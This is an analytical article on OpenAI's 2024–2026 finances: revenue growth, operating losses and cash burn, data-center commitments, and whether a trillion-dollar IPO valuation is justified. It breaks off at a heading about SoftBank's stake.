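OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to the audited accounts. Revenue in the first half of 2025 was about $4.3 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's first-half revenue rises 16% to about $4.3 billion, The Information reports* (2025), so second-half revenue must have been about $8.8 billion, about twice as much.

The leaked revenue total for January to March 2026, $5.7 billion, averages $1.9 billion a month, so OpenAI's announced figure of $2 billion a month, or $24 billion annualized, was reasonable. RTÉ's *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualised revenue* put annualized revenue at $21.4 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $25 billion at the end of February. These figures can all be roughly right, because annualized revenue depends on which few weeks a company extrapolates to a full year.

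Revenue growth slowed in the spring. Revenue for April to June was $6.7 billion, 18% more than in the previous quarter, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (2026). Revenue then jumped by almost 50% to $10 billion for July to September. According to Quartz (2026), Friar and Taylor credited the faster growth in July to the GPT-5.6 models, Codex and ChatGPT Work, an agent for businesses. Bloomberg also credited "aggressive price cuts", according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

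OpenAI told investors that it had ended September with about $50 billion in annualized revenue. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that this was $20 billion less than the figure it had given them a month earlier, though the higher figure may have been a forecast for the end of the year. The quarterly total fits the lower figure. If annualized revenue rose steadily from $30 billion at the start of July to $50 billion at the end of September, it averaged $40 billion, which gives $10 billion for the quarter. A rise to $70 billion would have given $12.5 billion.

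OpenAI forecast 2026 revenue of $36 billion in a July presentation that the Financial Times saw. It had taken in $22.4 billion by the end of September and needed $13.6 billion more. Without any growth from September's rate, it would bring in $12.5 billion in the last quarter, so the forecast looks achievable.

### Subscriptions, businesses and advertising

Business customers supplied more than 40% of OpenAI's revenue in March. On 4 November Brockman said they brought in most of OpenAI's revenue. Kitson wrote "the bulk", but the share may be only a little over half. Brockman also said the business side had doubled in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese article based partly on the Wall Street Journal's reporting.

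These statements are consistent. If businesses supplied 40% of second-quarter revenue, they paid about $2.7 billion. Doubling that gives $5.4 billion, or 54% of the third quarter's $10 billion. Revenue from everyone else would then have risen only about 15%, from $4 billion to $4.6 billion. OpenAI has not published the split, but this estimate suggests that businesses accounted for most of the summer's growth.

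Most of the rest comes from ChatGPT subscriptions. In March OpenAI had more than 50 million subscribers among over 900 million weekly users, or about one in 18. PitchBook (2026) estimated that 41% of subscribers leave within a year, so OpenAI would have to find about 20 million new ones a year to replace them.

Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February and said in August that they were bringing in $1 billion on an annualized basis. The research firm Sacra put OpenAI's total annualized revenue at $40 billion in July, so ads made up about 2.5% of it. OpenAI had forecast $2.4 billion from ads in 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*, but it will almost certainly miss that. Even if it had earned the August rate of $83 million in every month from February to August,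 it would need about $455 million a month for the rest of the year, more than five times that rate.

A few of OpenAI's customers are also shareholders. In 2025 SoftBank paid OpenAI $867 million and Microsoft paid it $303 million, according to Zitron. If all of that counted as revenue, the two companies supplied 9% of the year's total.

### What OpenAI spends

The audited accounts divide OpenAI's costs into four groups and show how much of each Microsoft charged for.

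| | 2024 | 2025 | Per dollar of 2025 revenue | Microsoft's charges in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion | $1.47 | $10.59 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion | $0.57 | $6.05 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion | $0.44 | $0.53 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion | $0.12 | $0.04 billion |
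| Total | $12.48 billion | $33.98 billion | $2.60 | $17.21 billion |

Research and development spending includes researchers' pay and the computing OpenAI uses to develop new models. Zitron thinks the $10.59 billion Microsoft charged was most likely for training. If so, training with Microsoft alone accounted for more than half of that spending and equaled 81% of OpenAI's revenue.

Cost of revenue is mainly the cost of running finished models for users, which engineers call inference. Sacra estimates that inference cost $8.4 billion in 2025, more than OpenAI's entire reported cost of revenue. That estimate may be too high, or OpenAI may record some of the cost of serving free users as marketing. Microsoft's $527 million charge for sales and marketing is some evidence for the second explanation, because it is hard to explain otherwise.

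PitchBook estimates that OpenAI spends about $2.9 billion a year serving 910 million free users, or a little over $3 each. That is cheap for a chance to sell someone a subscription or show them ads, but the total is nearly a quarter of OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

Sales and marketing was the only cost category that grew faster than revenue in 2025. It rose fivefold, while revenue rose 3.5-fold.

Research contributes more to OpenAI's losses than inference does. In 2025 OpenAI would have lost money even if serving its users had cost it nothing. The Next Web's *OpenAI burned $3.7bn in the first quarter, The Information reports* attributes the high costs to inference, which it says gets more expensive to deliver as more people use the models. The total bill does rise, but OpenAI now spends less to serve each dollar of revenue. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of revenue,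 rose from 33% to 39% in the year to early 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*.

The accounts spread staff pay across all four groups. OpenAI pays part of it in shares, which were worth $2.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, an average of about $510,000 for each of its roughly 4,500 employees.

### Why the loss is larger than the cash burn

The Decoder, citing shareholder documents, reported that OpenAI had a net loss of $21.3 billion, an operating loss of $9.3 billion and a cash burn of $3.7 billion in the first three months of 2026. The losses are larger than the cash burn because they include costs that OpenAI has not paid yet and some that it will never pay in cash. Cash burn includes only the money that comes in and goes out, excluding money from investors.

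| First quarter of 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Net loss | $21.3 billion |
| Remove the change in value of investors' rights | −$12.4 billion |
| Remove interest and other income (estimated) | +$0.4 billion |
| Operating loss | $9.3 billion |
| Remove pay in shares | −$2.3 billion |
| Remove other differences (estimated) | −$3.3 billion |
| Cash burn | $3.7 billion |

The $12.4 billion is purely an accounting charge. Before the October 2025 recapitalization, investors held interests that could convert into shares, and OpenAI had to record them as a liability. If an investor paid $1 billion for such an interest and the company's value then doubled, the interest would be worth $2 billion, and OpenAI would record a $1 billion loss without paying out any cash. OpenAI was still recording similar charges in early 2026.

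Stock-based pay is a real cost, but existing shareholders bear it because their stakes shrink. The remaining $3.3 billion probably comes mostly from gaps between when costs and revenue are recorded and when cash changes hands. OpenAI can use computing in March and pay for it in May, and customers may pay in advance for a year's subscription. OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of 2025, so unpaid bills can easily be this large.

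The same accounting charge inflated OpenAI's 2025 net loss. Zitron put the charge at $41.55 billion, while the Financial Times put it at roughly $30 billion, according to ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026). The net loss was $38.5 billion, nearly eight times the 2024 figure, but that increase is a poor guide to how the business was doing. The operating loss, which excludes the charge, rose 2.4-fold, from $8.78 billion to $20.92 billion. As a share of revenue, it fell from 237% to 160%. OpenAI had aimed to burn $8.5 billion in cash in 2025, according to Reuters.

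### The newest results

The losses reported in August and November are based on different definitions. In August, SiliconANGLE reported an operating loss of $12.3 billion for April to June. In November, Landymore reported a loss of $10.1 billion for the same quarter and $10.9 billion for July to September. The loss grew between the two quarters by Landymore's figures, but comparing the $12.3 billion with the $10.9 billion would wrongly suggest that it shrank.

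The November figures are adjusted to exclude share-based pay. That pay came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界, so the full operating loss was probably about $13.5 billion.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Loss as a share of revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.7 billion | $8.8 billion | 237% | Leaked audited accounts |
| 2025 | $13.1 billion | $20.9 billion | 160% | Leaked audited accounts |
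| January–March 2026 | $5.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 163% | Leaked shareholder documents |
| April–June 2026 | $6.7 billion | $12.3 billion | 184% | Unnamed sources on figures given to investors |
| July–September 2026 | $10.0 billion | About $13.5 billion | 135% | Leaked investor documents; loss partly estimated |

In the first nine months of 2026, OpenAI lost about $35 billion on revenue of $22.4 billion. Its loss was smallest relative to revenue in the third quarter, but it still grew in dollars, and OpenAI has to raise money from investors to cover it.

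### The $600 billion computing plan

In May, Quartz reported that OpenAI planned to spend $600 billion on chips and data centers over five years. Spread evenly, that is $120 billion a year, which is five times OpenAI's annualized revenue in the spring ($24 billion) and 2.4 times its annualized revenue in September ($50 billion).

The $600 billion was OpenAI's target for spending by 2030, which it gave investors in February and presented as a more moderate plan. By July the forecast had risen to about $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the February figure covered computing and the July figure also included infrastructure.

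The $600 billion is a plan, though journalists often call it a commitment, and OpenAI can change a plan more easily than it can get out of a contract. OpenAI had about $665 billion of purchase commitments at the end of March, mostly for renting data centers and chips, according to The Next Web. That figure comes from leaked financial statements, so it is the best guide to what OpenAI has signed.

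Adding up press releases gives larger totals. In October 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts* counted deals for more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity at roughly $50 billion per gigawatt. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz estimated a total of $1.15 trillion for 2025 to 2035, and Rolfes used the same figure in his April 2026 note for PitchBook.

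| Supplier | Announced total |
|---|---|
| Broadcom | $350 billion |
| Oracle | $300 billion |
| Microsoft | $250 billion |
| Amazon Web Services | $138 billion |
| Nvidia | $100 billion |
| AMD | $90 billion |
| CoreWeave | $22.4 billion |

Rolfes's own list, shown here, adds up to $1.25 trillion because it includes the $100 billion that OpenAI added to its Amazon contract in February. It also includes the $100 billion Nvidia deal, which the spring investment had replaced, and leaves out the chipmaker Cerebras. According to MicroVentures, Cerebras had $24.6 billion of contracted future sales at the end of 2025, a significant part of them to OpenAI.

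### How binding the contracts are

Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave, the four companies on the list that rent out computing, account for $710 billion. That is close to the $665 billion in OpenAI's statements, and OpenAI had already paid for some of the computing by March, which narrows the gap. The similar totals suggest that the rental contracts are firm and that the deals with the chipmakers Broadcom, Nvidia and AMD are largely plans that OpenAI can still change.

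Microsoft's commercial backlog, the sales its customers have contracted for but it has not yet delivered, rose from $392 billion to $625 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4*. OpenAI made up 45% of the new total, or about $281 billion, and Microsoft's managers told analysts that the contracts were already signed and ran for several years, according to an earnings call transcript, StatementDog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

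Rolfes warned that these commitments "do not flex downward", while revenue can. That is probably true of the rental contracts legally, but a supplier that depends on OpenAI for nearly half of its backlog might accept a smaller or slower contract if OpenAI could not otherwise pay. Shareholders could not count on this, and OpenAI would presumably have to give something in return.

None of the $665 billion appears as debt. At the end of March, OpenAI reported no debt and less than $750 million in lease liabilities, and its capital spending for the quarter was only $46 million. This accounting is ordinary even though the future bills are unusually large, but The Next Web called the balance sheet "suspiciously clean". A company does not usually owe money for a service until it has received it, so rent for a data center that opens in 2028 is not yet a debt.

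### When the payments fall due

OpenAI's computing payments rise as data centers open. PitchBook estimated that its committed computing would cost $15 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2027 and $80 billion in 2028. The 2026 figure looks too low, since Microsoft alone charged OpenAI $17.2 billion in 2025. The 2027 figure conflicts with an April note in which Rolfes expected the Oracle contract alone to require $60 billion a year from 2027. Rolfes's number spreads the contract's $300 billion evenly over five years, but Oracle can hardly charge the full average while it is still building. Outside estimates of the timing are rough, but they consistently show the bills rising steeply after 2026.

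OpenAI will also take on much longer-running payments for the Ohio campus that Nvidia is backing. It will lease the campus for up to 20 years from SB Energy, a SoftBank-backed developer, and expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028, according to Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*. Nvidia's credit support covers certain lease and power payments and the value of some of the buildings and equipment. The support was meant to help SB Energy get financing, which suggests that lenders did not think OpenAI's promise to pay rent was enough.

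OpenAI justifies buying so much computing by arguing that revenue follows capacity. In January Friar pointed out that capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while annualized revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Revenue Rises Via Compute Expansion*. The ratio stayed at around $10 billion of revenue per gigawatt. This does not prove that computing brought in the revenue, because OpenAI may have rented more computing in response to demand. The investment also pays back slowly. Nvidia puts the total cost of a gigawatt at $50 billion to $60 billion, so at Friar's ratio, matching that cost would take five or six years of revenue, even without counting staff costs.

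### What the $115 billion means

The $115 billion that Isaac and Metz expected OpenAI to spend over four years is almost certainly net cash burn. It can't be total spending, because that would average less than $29 billion a year and OpenAI had already spent $34 billion in 2025. An online commentator quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why OpenAI's Trillion-Dollar Compute Web Blurs the Lines Between Procurement and Investment* described it as money OpenAI would burn through 2029. That article gave OpenAI's valuation as $500 billion, so the forecast was probably at least six months old when the Times used it.

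The $122 billion OpenAI raised in the spring would have slightly more than covered the $115 billion in cash burn it had earlier forecast until 2029, without an IPO, but its newer forecasts were much higher. In May it expected to burn about $305 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to Stan, and in July it reduced this to $278 billion. The July forecast averages about $56 billion a year, nearly twice the average of the older four-year forecast.

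OpenAI began 2026 with $40 billion in cash and securities. The additional $122 billion brings that to $162 billion, which would leave it $116 billion short by the end of 2030. If OpenAI used up its cash at an even pace, it would run out in late 2028. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI was on course to use up the money it raised in the spring by 2028, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*. The private round of around $30 billion that Kitson described in November would cover about a quarter of that $116 billion shortfall.

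OpenAI was in no immediate danger, with more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March. Since it had used $3.7 billion during the quarter, it must have received roughly $37 billion from investors. This matches the earlier estimate of $47 billion by 1 April, which includes the $10 billion SoftBank paid that day. In August, Friar told staff that the money raised gave OpenAI flexibility about when to list, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026).

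The July presentation also forecast total revenue of $840 billion from 2026 to 2030. If OpenAI collects that and still burns $278 billion, it will spend about $1.12 trillion in five years. Roughly three-quarters of that would go to computing and infrastructure, slightly more than its total revenue. Stan explains that OpenAI could raise its computing forecast and lower its forecast cash burn at the same time because partners are paying for much of the construction. This mostly delays the cost, because OpenAI will pay the partners rent, some of it after 2030. A higher revenue forecast could also have lowered the forecast cash burn.

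### The missed targets and Friar's warning

OpenAI's ability to pay its bills depends on fast growth, and early in 2026 it was growing more slowly than planned. The Wall Street Journal reported in late April that it had missed several monthly revenue targets. ChatGPT also had only about 900 million weekly users in February, short of the 1 billion OpenAI had aimed for by the end of 2025 (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’ says Wedbush’s Dan Ives*). The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in* attributes the misses largely to competition from Anthropic and Google. Nobody has published the revenue targets, so it is unclear how far short OpenAI fell.

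Friar had told other leaders that OpenAI might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue did not grow fast enough, according to *OpenAI Misses Key Revenue, User Targets in High-Stakes Sprint Toward IPO*, OODA Loop's summary of the Journal's article. She was working with other executives to control spending, ICTbusiness reported. Directors were examining the data center deals more closely and questioning Altman's wish to buy more computing power while growth slowed, according to Quartz (2026).

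In their joint statement, Altman and Friar disputed the reported split between them, but not the missed targets. Their shared wish to buy as much computing as they could is also compatible with Friar's reported warning, since a finance chief can want that and still worry about how much the company can afford.

Her warning was conditional, and the results since April have been mixed. Revenue grew 18% in the second quarter, which would have done little to reassure her, and almost 50% in the third, which helped a good deal. By the end of September, OpenAI's annualized revenue was above PitchBook's estimate of its computing payments for 2027 but still well below the $80 billion estimated for 2028.

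## What a trillion-dollar valuation assumes and why investors doubted it

OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a quarter, so investors could not price it as a multiple of its profits, as they would with most large companies. They had to use its revenue, or estimate the profits it might earn in the 2030s. In June, Aswath Damodaran, a New York University professor known for his work on valuation, discussed the same problem in valuing SpaceX. OpenAI had all the difficulties that his interviewer listed in excessreturnspod's *Full Transcript*: uncertain growth, losses, few comparable companies and huge capital needs.

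### Multiples of revenue

OpenAI's price-to-sales multiple, its value divided by its yearly revenue, depends heavily on which revenue investors use.

| Revenue used | Amount | Multiple at $852 billion | Multiple at $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $13.07 billion | 65 | 77 |
| Twelve months to June 2026 | $21.2 billion | 40 | 47 |
| March 2026, annualized | $24 billion | 36 | 42 |
| 2026, OpenAI's July forecast | $36 billion | 24 | 28 |
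| End of September 2026, annualized | $50 billion | 17 | 20 |

OpenAI had grown so much by the spring that the 2025 figure makes it look too expensive. The annualized figures are more up to date but less certain. In a September IPO, investors would probably have focused most on revenue for the 12 months to June, the latest full year in the prospectus.

A valuation of 47 times sales would have been very high. Nvidia, which is extremely profitable, traded at 24 times sales in May. The median US technology company that listed in 2025 sold its shares at 11.8 times sales, and even in 2000, at the end of the internet bubble, the median was 31.7. These medians come from *Initial Public Offerings* (2026) by Jay Ritter, a University of Florida finance professor who keeps the standard database of US IPOs. But the companies that listed in 2000 were tiny, with median sales of $12.4 million. OpenAI's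 revenue is much less likely to vanish than theirs was, but much harder to multiply by ten.

In July Rolfes calculated how much annualized revenue OpenAI would need for a $1 trillion valuation. It would need $29 billion at its own multiple of about 34, $49 billion at Anthropic's multiple of 20.5, and $67 billion at a multiple of 15, which Rolfes considered normal for a mature technology company. Rolfes thought OpenAI might take 12 to 18 months to reach $49 billion, but by the company's own figures it took less than three months.

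The gap between the two companies' multiples was also smaller than it looked, because Anthropic reported gross revenue and OpenAI reported net revenue. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider that keeps $30, gross revenue is $100 and net revenue is $70. Rolfes cut Anthropic's revenue by 30% to allow for this, which raised its multiple from 20.5 to about 29. OpenAI's higher multiple accounted for $340 billion of its valuation on the reported figures, but about $120 billion after the adjustment.

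Rolfes still considered OpenAI overpriced, because PitchBook scored the quality of its business at 4.53 out of 10 and Anthropic's at 8.20. That valued OpenAI at $188 billion per point and Anthropic at $118 billion. This is a weak argument, because the measure makes any large company look expensive. The cheapest company on PitchBook's list, at $14 billion per point, was the AI laboratory SSI, which had the lowest score and no revenue. A better comparison is annualized net revenue per dollar of equity raised, which was 14 cents for OpenAI and about 26 cents for Anthropic.

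### Working backwards from a trillion dollars

The other method starts from future profits. An investor who wants to earn 10% a year should pay at most $91 today for $100 due in a year, and $39 for $100 due in ten years. In principle, a company is worth all the cash it will ever be able to pay its owners, with each year's amount discounted this way. OpenAI expects to burn $278 billion by the end of 2030, so nearly all of its value has to come from later years. Its price therefore depends heavily on the return investors want. If they want 15% a year, $100 due in ten years is worth $25 today instead of $39.

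Investors can calculate the profit OpenAI would need to justify a given price, although nobody can forecast its 2036 profit with any confidence. Suppose they buy the company at $1 trillion and want a return of 10% a year for ten years. If OpenAI pays no dividends and issues no new shares, it has to be worth about $2.6 trillion in 2036. At 25 times yearly profit, that requires a profit of about $104 billion. If OpenAI keeps 25 cents of every dollar of revenue as profit, it needs about $415 billion of yearly revenue.

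Each of the other rows below changes one assumption.

| Assumptions | Value in ten years | Yearly profit | Yearly revenue | Growth needed from $36 billion in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $2.6 trillion | $104 billion | $415 billion | 28% a year |
| Investors want 15% a year | $4.0 trillion | $162 billion | $647 billion | 33% a year |
| OpenAI keeps 15 cents per dollar | $2.6 trillion | $104 billion | $692 billion | 34% a year |
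| Investors pay 35 times profit | $2.6 trillion | $74 billion | $296 billion | 23% a year |

The profit margin is probably the hardest of these assumptions to meet. OpenAI's gross margin was 39% early in 2026. At that level, a 25% profit margin would leave 14 cents of each dollar of revenue for research, marketing, administration and tax. In 2025, OpenAI spent $2.03 per dollar of revenue on research, marketing and administration alone.

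The example also understates the revenue OpenAI would need, because it ignores new shares. The company may have to raise about $116 billion more by 2030. Doing so at a $1 trillion valuation would increase the share count by about 12%, and revenue in ten years would need to be about $463 billion for the first buyers to earn their 10%. Paying staff in shares at the third-quarter rate would increase the share count by roughly another 1% a year.

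OpenAI's own plan, for more than $280 billion of revenue in 2030, is much more ambitious than the example. If OpenAI meets that target, growth of about 7% a year afterward would be enough to reach $415 billion by 2036. But Rolfes calculated that meeting it would take growth of 75% to 80% a year for more than four years. Investors who believe the plan should find $1 trillion cheap, so most of the disagreement about the price is about OpenAI's growth over the next four years.

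An investor can also accept the price without expecting OpenAI to succeed. Suppose she thinks the company has a 20% chance of being worth $10 trillion in ten years, a 30% chance of being worth $2 trillion, and a 50% chance of being worth nothing. The average is $2.6 trillion, about what a 10% annual return requires. A fund that owns hundreds of companies can take that bet more comfortably than someone who puts much of her savings into one stock.

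### The doubts of May and June 2026

The cash burn was an obvious worry. In *Making Sense Of The AI IPO Tsunami Heading For Wall Street*, published in Forbes on 4 June, Paulo Carvão (2026) asked whether AI companies could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing and "grow fast enough to justify trillion-dollar valuations". Carvão also pointed out that investors would be pricing them on public accounts for the first time. In July Rolfes reported that OpenAI expected to burn $63 billion in 2027 and estimated that it would not break even until about 2030.

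Rolfes wrote that OpenAI expected to break even in 2026, excluding the cost of training new models. This figure helps in judging whether existing products can cover their own costs, but it is a generous way to judge the company, because customers would soon leave if OpenAI stopped training models.

Investors also doubted that OpenAI could hold off its rivals. Damodaran thought SpaceX's AI business faced competitive pressure, heavy investment and an "ego" battle with Altman, Malik (2026) reported on 5 June in *Musk-Altman Rivalry Could Become A 'UFC Match' Funded By Shareholders*. OpenAI's shareholders would be funding the other side of that battle. Rolfes was more worried about Google, which can put its models in front of its existing users, and about Anthropic's strength in selling coding tools to businesses. Even if OpenAI kept its customers, competition could force it to cut prices. If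 that kept its margin at 15%, it would need $692 billion of revenue in the example above instead of $415 billion.

Andrew Ross Sorkin wrote in the New York Times on 9 June that it was an open question whether there was "enough investor capacity" for three giant IPOs in quick succession, according to The Week. The worry that investors lacked the money was reasonable, because all US IPOs in 2025 raised about $45 billion, less than the $60 billion OpenAI had considered raising on its own. Goldman Sachs estimated that expiring lock-ups could also release about $500 billion of shares in 2026, according to Carson Group's *The Summer of Mega-IPOs*. Anthropic later raised at least $81 billion, so the market could absorb more than the 2025 total suggested, but whether it also had room for OpenAI is still untested.

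OpenAI had not held any pre-IPO meetings with investors, according to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026). Rolfes therefore seems to go too far in treating the late-June choice between a lower price and a later listing as the closest OpenAI had come to a real test of demand.

### How earlier IPOs performed

Several skeptics pointed to the performance of earlier IPOs. The Economist's *SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic fuel mega IPO ambitions* noted that Uber was losing money when it listed in 2019, and needed four years and positive cash flow before its shares rose reliably above their IPO price. On 26 May Randewich of Reuters published an analysis of the 50 IPOs with the highest valuations in the previous five years. Buying all of them at the offering price would have returned 27% on average, compared with 53% from buying the S&P 500 on the same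 dates. About three-quarters of the 50 did worse than the index.

Two chip designers accounted for most of the 27% average gain. Astera Labs had risen more than 700% and Arm about 400%, so the other 48 companies had gained only about 5% on average. The electric car maker Rivian had lost 82%. "It's difficult to make money unless you're in the early stages," Dennis Dick, a trader at Triple D Trading, told Reuters.

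Five years is a short period, and many of those companies listed in 2021, when share prices were very high. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2025) covers a longer period, with data on 9,181 US IPOs from 1980 to 2023. Over the three years after the close of their first day's trading, they returned 19.4% on average, 20.2 percentage points less than the market. But small companies account for most of that shortfall.

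| Companies, by sales before the IPO | Number | Three-year return compared with the market |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million, unprofitable | 2,863 | −40.5 points |
| Under $100 million, profitable | 2,305 | −25.3 points |
| Over $100 million, unprofitable | 1,011 | −2.3 points |
| Over $100 million, profitable | 3,002 | −3.0 points |
| $1 billion or more, profitable or not | 835 | −1.8 points |

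Carson Group warned that unprofitable IPOs had trailed the market by about 30 points. That is true of the whole sample but a poor guide to OpenAI, because about three-quarters of those companies had sales below $100 million in 2024 dollars. Among larger companies, the loss-making ones did about as well as the profitable ones. But when Ritter compared each IPO with an older company of similar size and price relative to its assets, the larger loss-makers trailed by 5.8 points, while the profitable companies led by 5.6 points. Profits therefore seem to matter somewhat, but losses alone are not a strong reason to expect a poor return from a company with OpenAI's sales.

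Investors who lose money on an IPO often lose it months after the listing. *The Dismal Track Record of IPOs* (Advisor Perspectives, 2022) describes a study by Hoechle, Karthaus and Schmid of almost 7,500 US IPOs from 1975 to 2014. After adjusting for risk, they found the worst performance exactly one year after listing, a shortfall of 2.4% per quarter. Avantis Investors, using Ritter's figures, found that IPOs usually beat similar companies for six months and then fell behind them. The end of lock-ups may explain some of the early weakness, but Avantis doubted that it explained the longer decline.

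Some lists of IPOs show much better returns. In June the Miami Herald reported an average total return of 388% for 152 companies. But Shopify and Palo Alto Networks, which had gained about 10,900% and 7,100%, contributed almost a third of that average, and 62 of the companies were at or below their offering price. The figure also doesn't adjust for the whole market's rise over the same years.

### The most expensive IPOs

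Ritter's strongest warning for OpenAI is about price. He told Schwab's *Are Initial Public Offerings (IPOs) Worth It?* (2026) that larger companies priced above ten times sales had done worse in the long run than cheaper ones, and that those priced above 40 times sales had generally been disappointing. That last group trailed the market by 15.4 points over three years. Ritter said such companies "must get a lot of things right" to justify the price.

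Only 14 of 4,110 IPOs by larger companies were priced above 40 times sales, according to Currency's *Mind the expectation gap* (2026). Their shares rose 35.4% on the first day, but 12 of the 14 went on to trail the market. That is close to the rate in the Reuters analysis, where about three-quarters of highly valued IPOs trailed the index, which would be 10 or 11 out of 14. The evidence suggests that very expensive IPOs are risky, but 14 companies are too few to measure the risk precisely.

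It is also unclear whether the 15.4 points are measured from the offering price or the first day's close. Schwab wrote that the figures assume a purchase at the first day's close. But both articles reported that IPOs priced below 40 times sales had beaten the market, while larger companies as a whole trailed it by about three points from the first close. Fourteen companies are far too few to explain that difference, so the figures probably measure returns from the offering price, which most ordinary investors can't get. Someone who bought after the 35% jump would have done considerably worse.

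Carson Group's article gives a much larger figure, also from Ritter's data: companies that traded above 40 times sales after their IPO lost 44.8% over three years and trailed the market by 58.5 percentage points. These companies seem to have been grouped by their price after the first day of trading, when their shares had already risen 93.6% on average. Many of them probably listed during the internet bubble, when the median technology IPO ended its first day at more than 40 times sales.

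By delaying its listing until early 2027, OpenAI could grow enough to remove one of the best objections to a trillion-dollar price. In September, $1 trillion would have been about 47 times its sales over the previous year, which puts it in Ritter's worst group. In early 2027, the same price would be about 28 times its 2026 sales, if it meets its forecast. OpenAI could then ask for up to $1.44 trillion without exceeding 40 times sales. The delay wouldn't make the shares safe, since 28 is still well above ten.

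### The case for paying a trillion dollars

The best argument for the price is growth. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose 70% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *消息称 OpenAI 新一轮融资遇阻，已调整为以 1.25 万亿美元估值筹集 200 亿美元* (杨, 2026). OpenAI expected $105 billion of revenue in 2027, about three times the 2026 figure. At that level, a $1 trillion valuation would be less than ten times 2027 sales, which is ordinary for a technology IPO. But to meet the forecast, annualized revenue would have to more than double from September's $50 billion, and growth had slowed suddenly in the second quarter.

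OpenAI also has an enormous number of users but earns little from most of them. In March, annualized non-business revenue was about $16 per weekly user. If OpenAI eventually had 2 billion users and got half of its revenue from businesses, it would need about $104 a year from each user, or less than $9 a month, to reach $415 billion in total revenue. That average is plausible if many more people subscribe or advertising becomes a large business. But most users still pay nothing, and OpenAI has not shown that it can make much money from them.

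OpenAI's gross margin has improved, and its revenue-share payments to Microsoft will stop once they reach the cap, which Rolfes put at $38 billion. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, so it would reach the cap after $190 billion of sales, probably in 2028 on its own forecasts. From then until the agreement ends in 2030, it would keep an extra 20 cents of every dollar of revenue. That could raise its margin a lot, though OpenAI may well spend the money on computing.

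The models are improving quickly, which is the main reason to think OpenAI's future could be very different from that of an ordinary software company. If AI can do a large share of the work that companies now pay people to do, $415 billion of revenue is a modest target. It is less clear that OpenAI would keep the profits. When several companies offer models of similar ability, customers can bargain, and OpenAI was already cutting its prices in the third quarter.

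Supporters can also point out that today's most valuable technology companies once looked expensive. Ritter told Schwab that Google was worth $28 billion after its first day of trading in 2004 and is now worth more than $4 trillion. He also said that Apple trailed the market for its first 22 years as a public company. But buyers of OpenAI cannot hope for anything like Google's return. Google's value has grown more than 140-fold since it listed, and to match that, a company that starts at $1 trillion would have to become worth more than the world economy produces in a year.

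Investors did later pay more than a trillion dollars for a similar company. Anthropic was worth $380 billion in February (O'Brien 2026, *Anthropic’s $380 billion valuation vaults it next to OpenAI, SpaceX*) and went public in November at $1.5 trillion. That was below the $2 trillion first expected (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*) but far above OpenAI's target. The sale showed that public investors would accept a price of this size for an AI laboratory, but it is weaker support for OpenAI's price because Anthropic was close to breaking even. Its quarterly operating loss was $567 million (杨), compared with OpenAI's $13.5 billion. An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that OpenAI was "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO" (Landymore 2026, *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*).

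Private investors were willing to value OpenAI above $1 trillion. In September they offered $1.2 trillion, while the company wanted $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). OpenAI then tried to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but later cut its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. By early December it had secured about $11 billion, Faisal reported, and one financial adviser described "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. The $1.25 trillion valuation was 47% above the spring valuation, but OpenAI's annualized revenue had roughly doubled, so investors were paying about 25 times revenue instead of 36.

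The $11 billion is evidence that Altman's target was plausible. But an IPO of the size OpenAI had considered would need to raise more than five times as much, mostly from new investors. Private investors may also get better terms than IPO buyers normally do, such as the preferred stock that SoftBank received in the spring.

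## How the listing news moved SoftBank and other shares

Most investors could not buy OpenAI shares in 2026, so many who wanted to profit from its IPO bought shares in SoftBank, a Tokyo-listed company that is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. SoftBank's shares rose almost 20% on the first trading day after the May reports, and fell 12.5% after the New York Times reported a likely delay. The OpenAI news probably contributed to both moves, but it is hard to attribute either move entirely to that news.

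### SoftBank's stake and its discount

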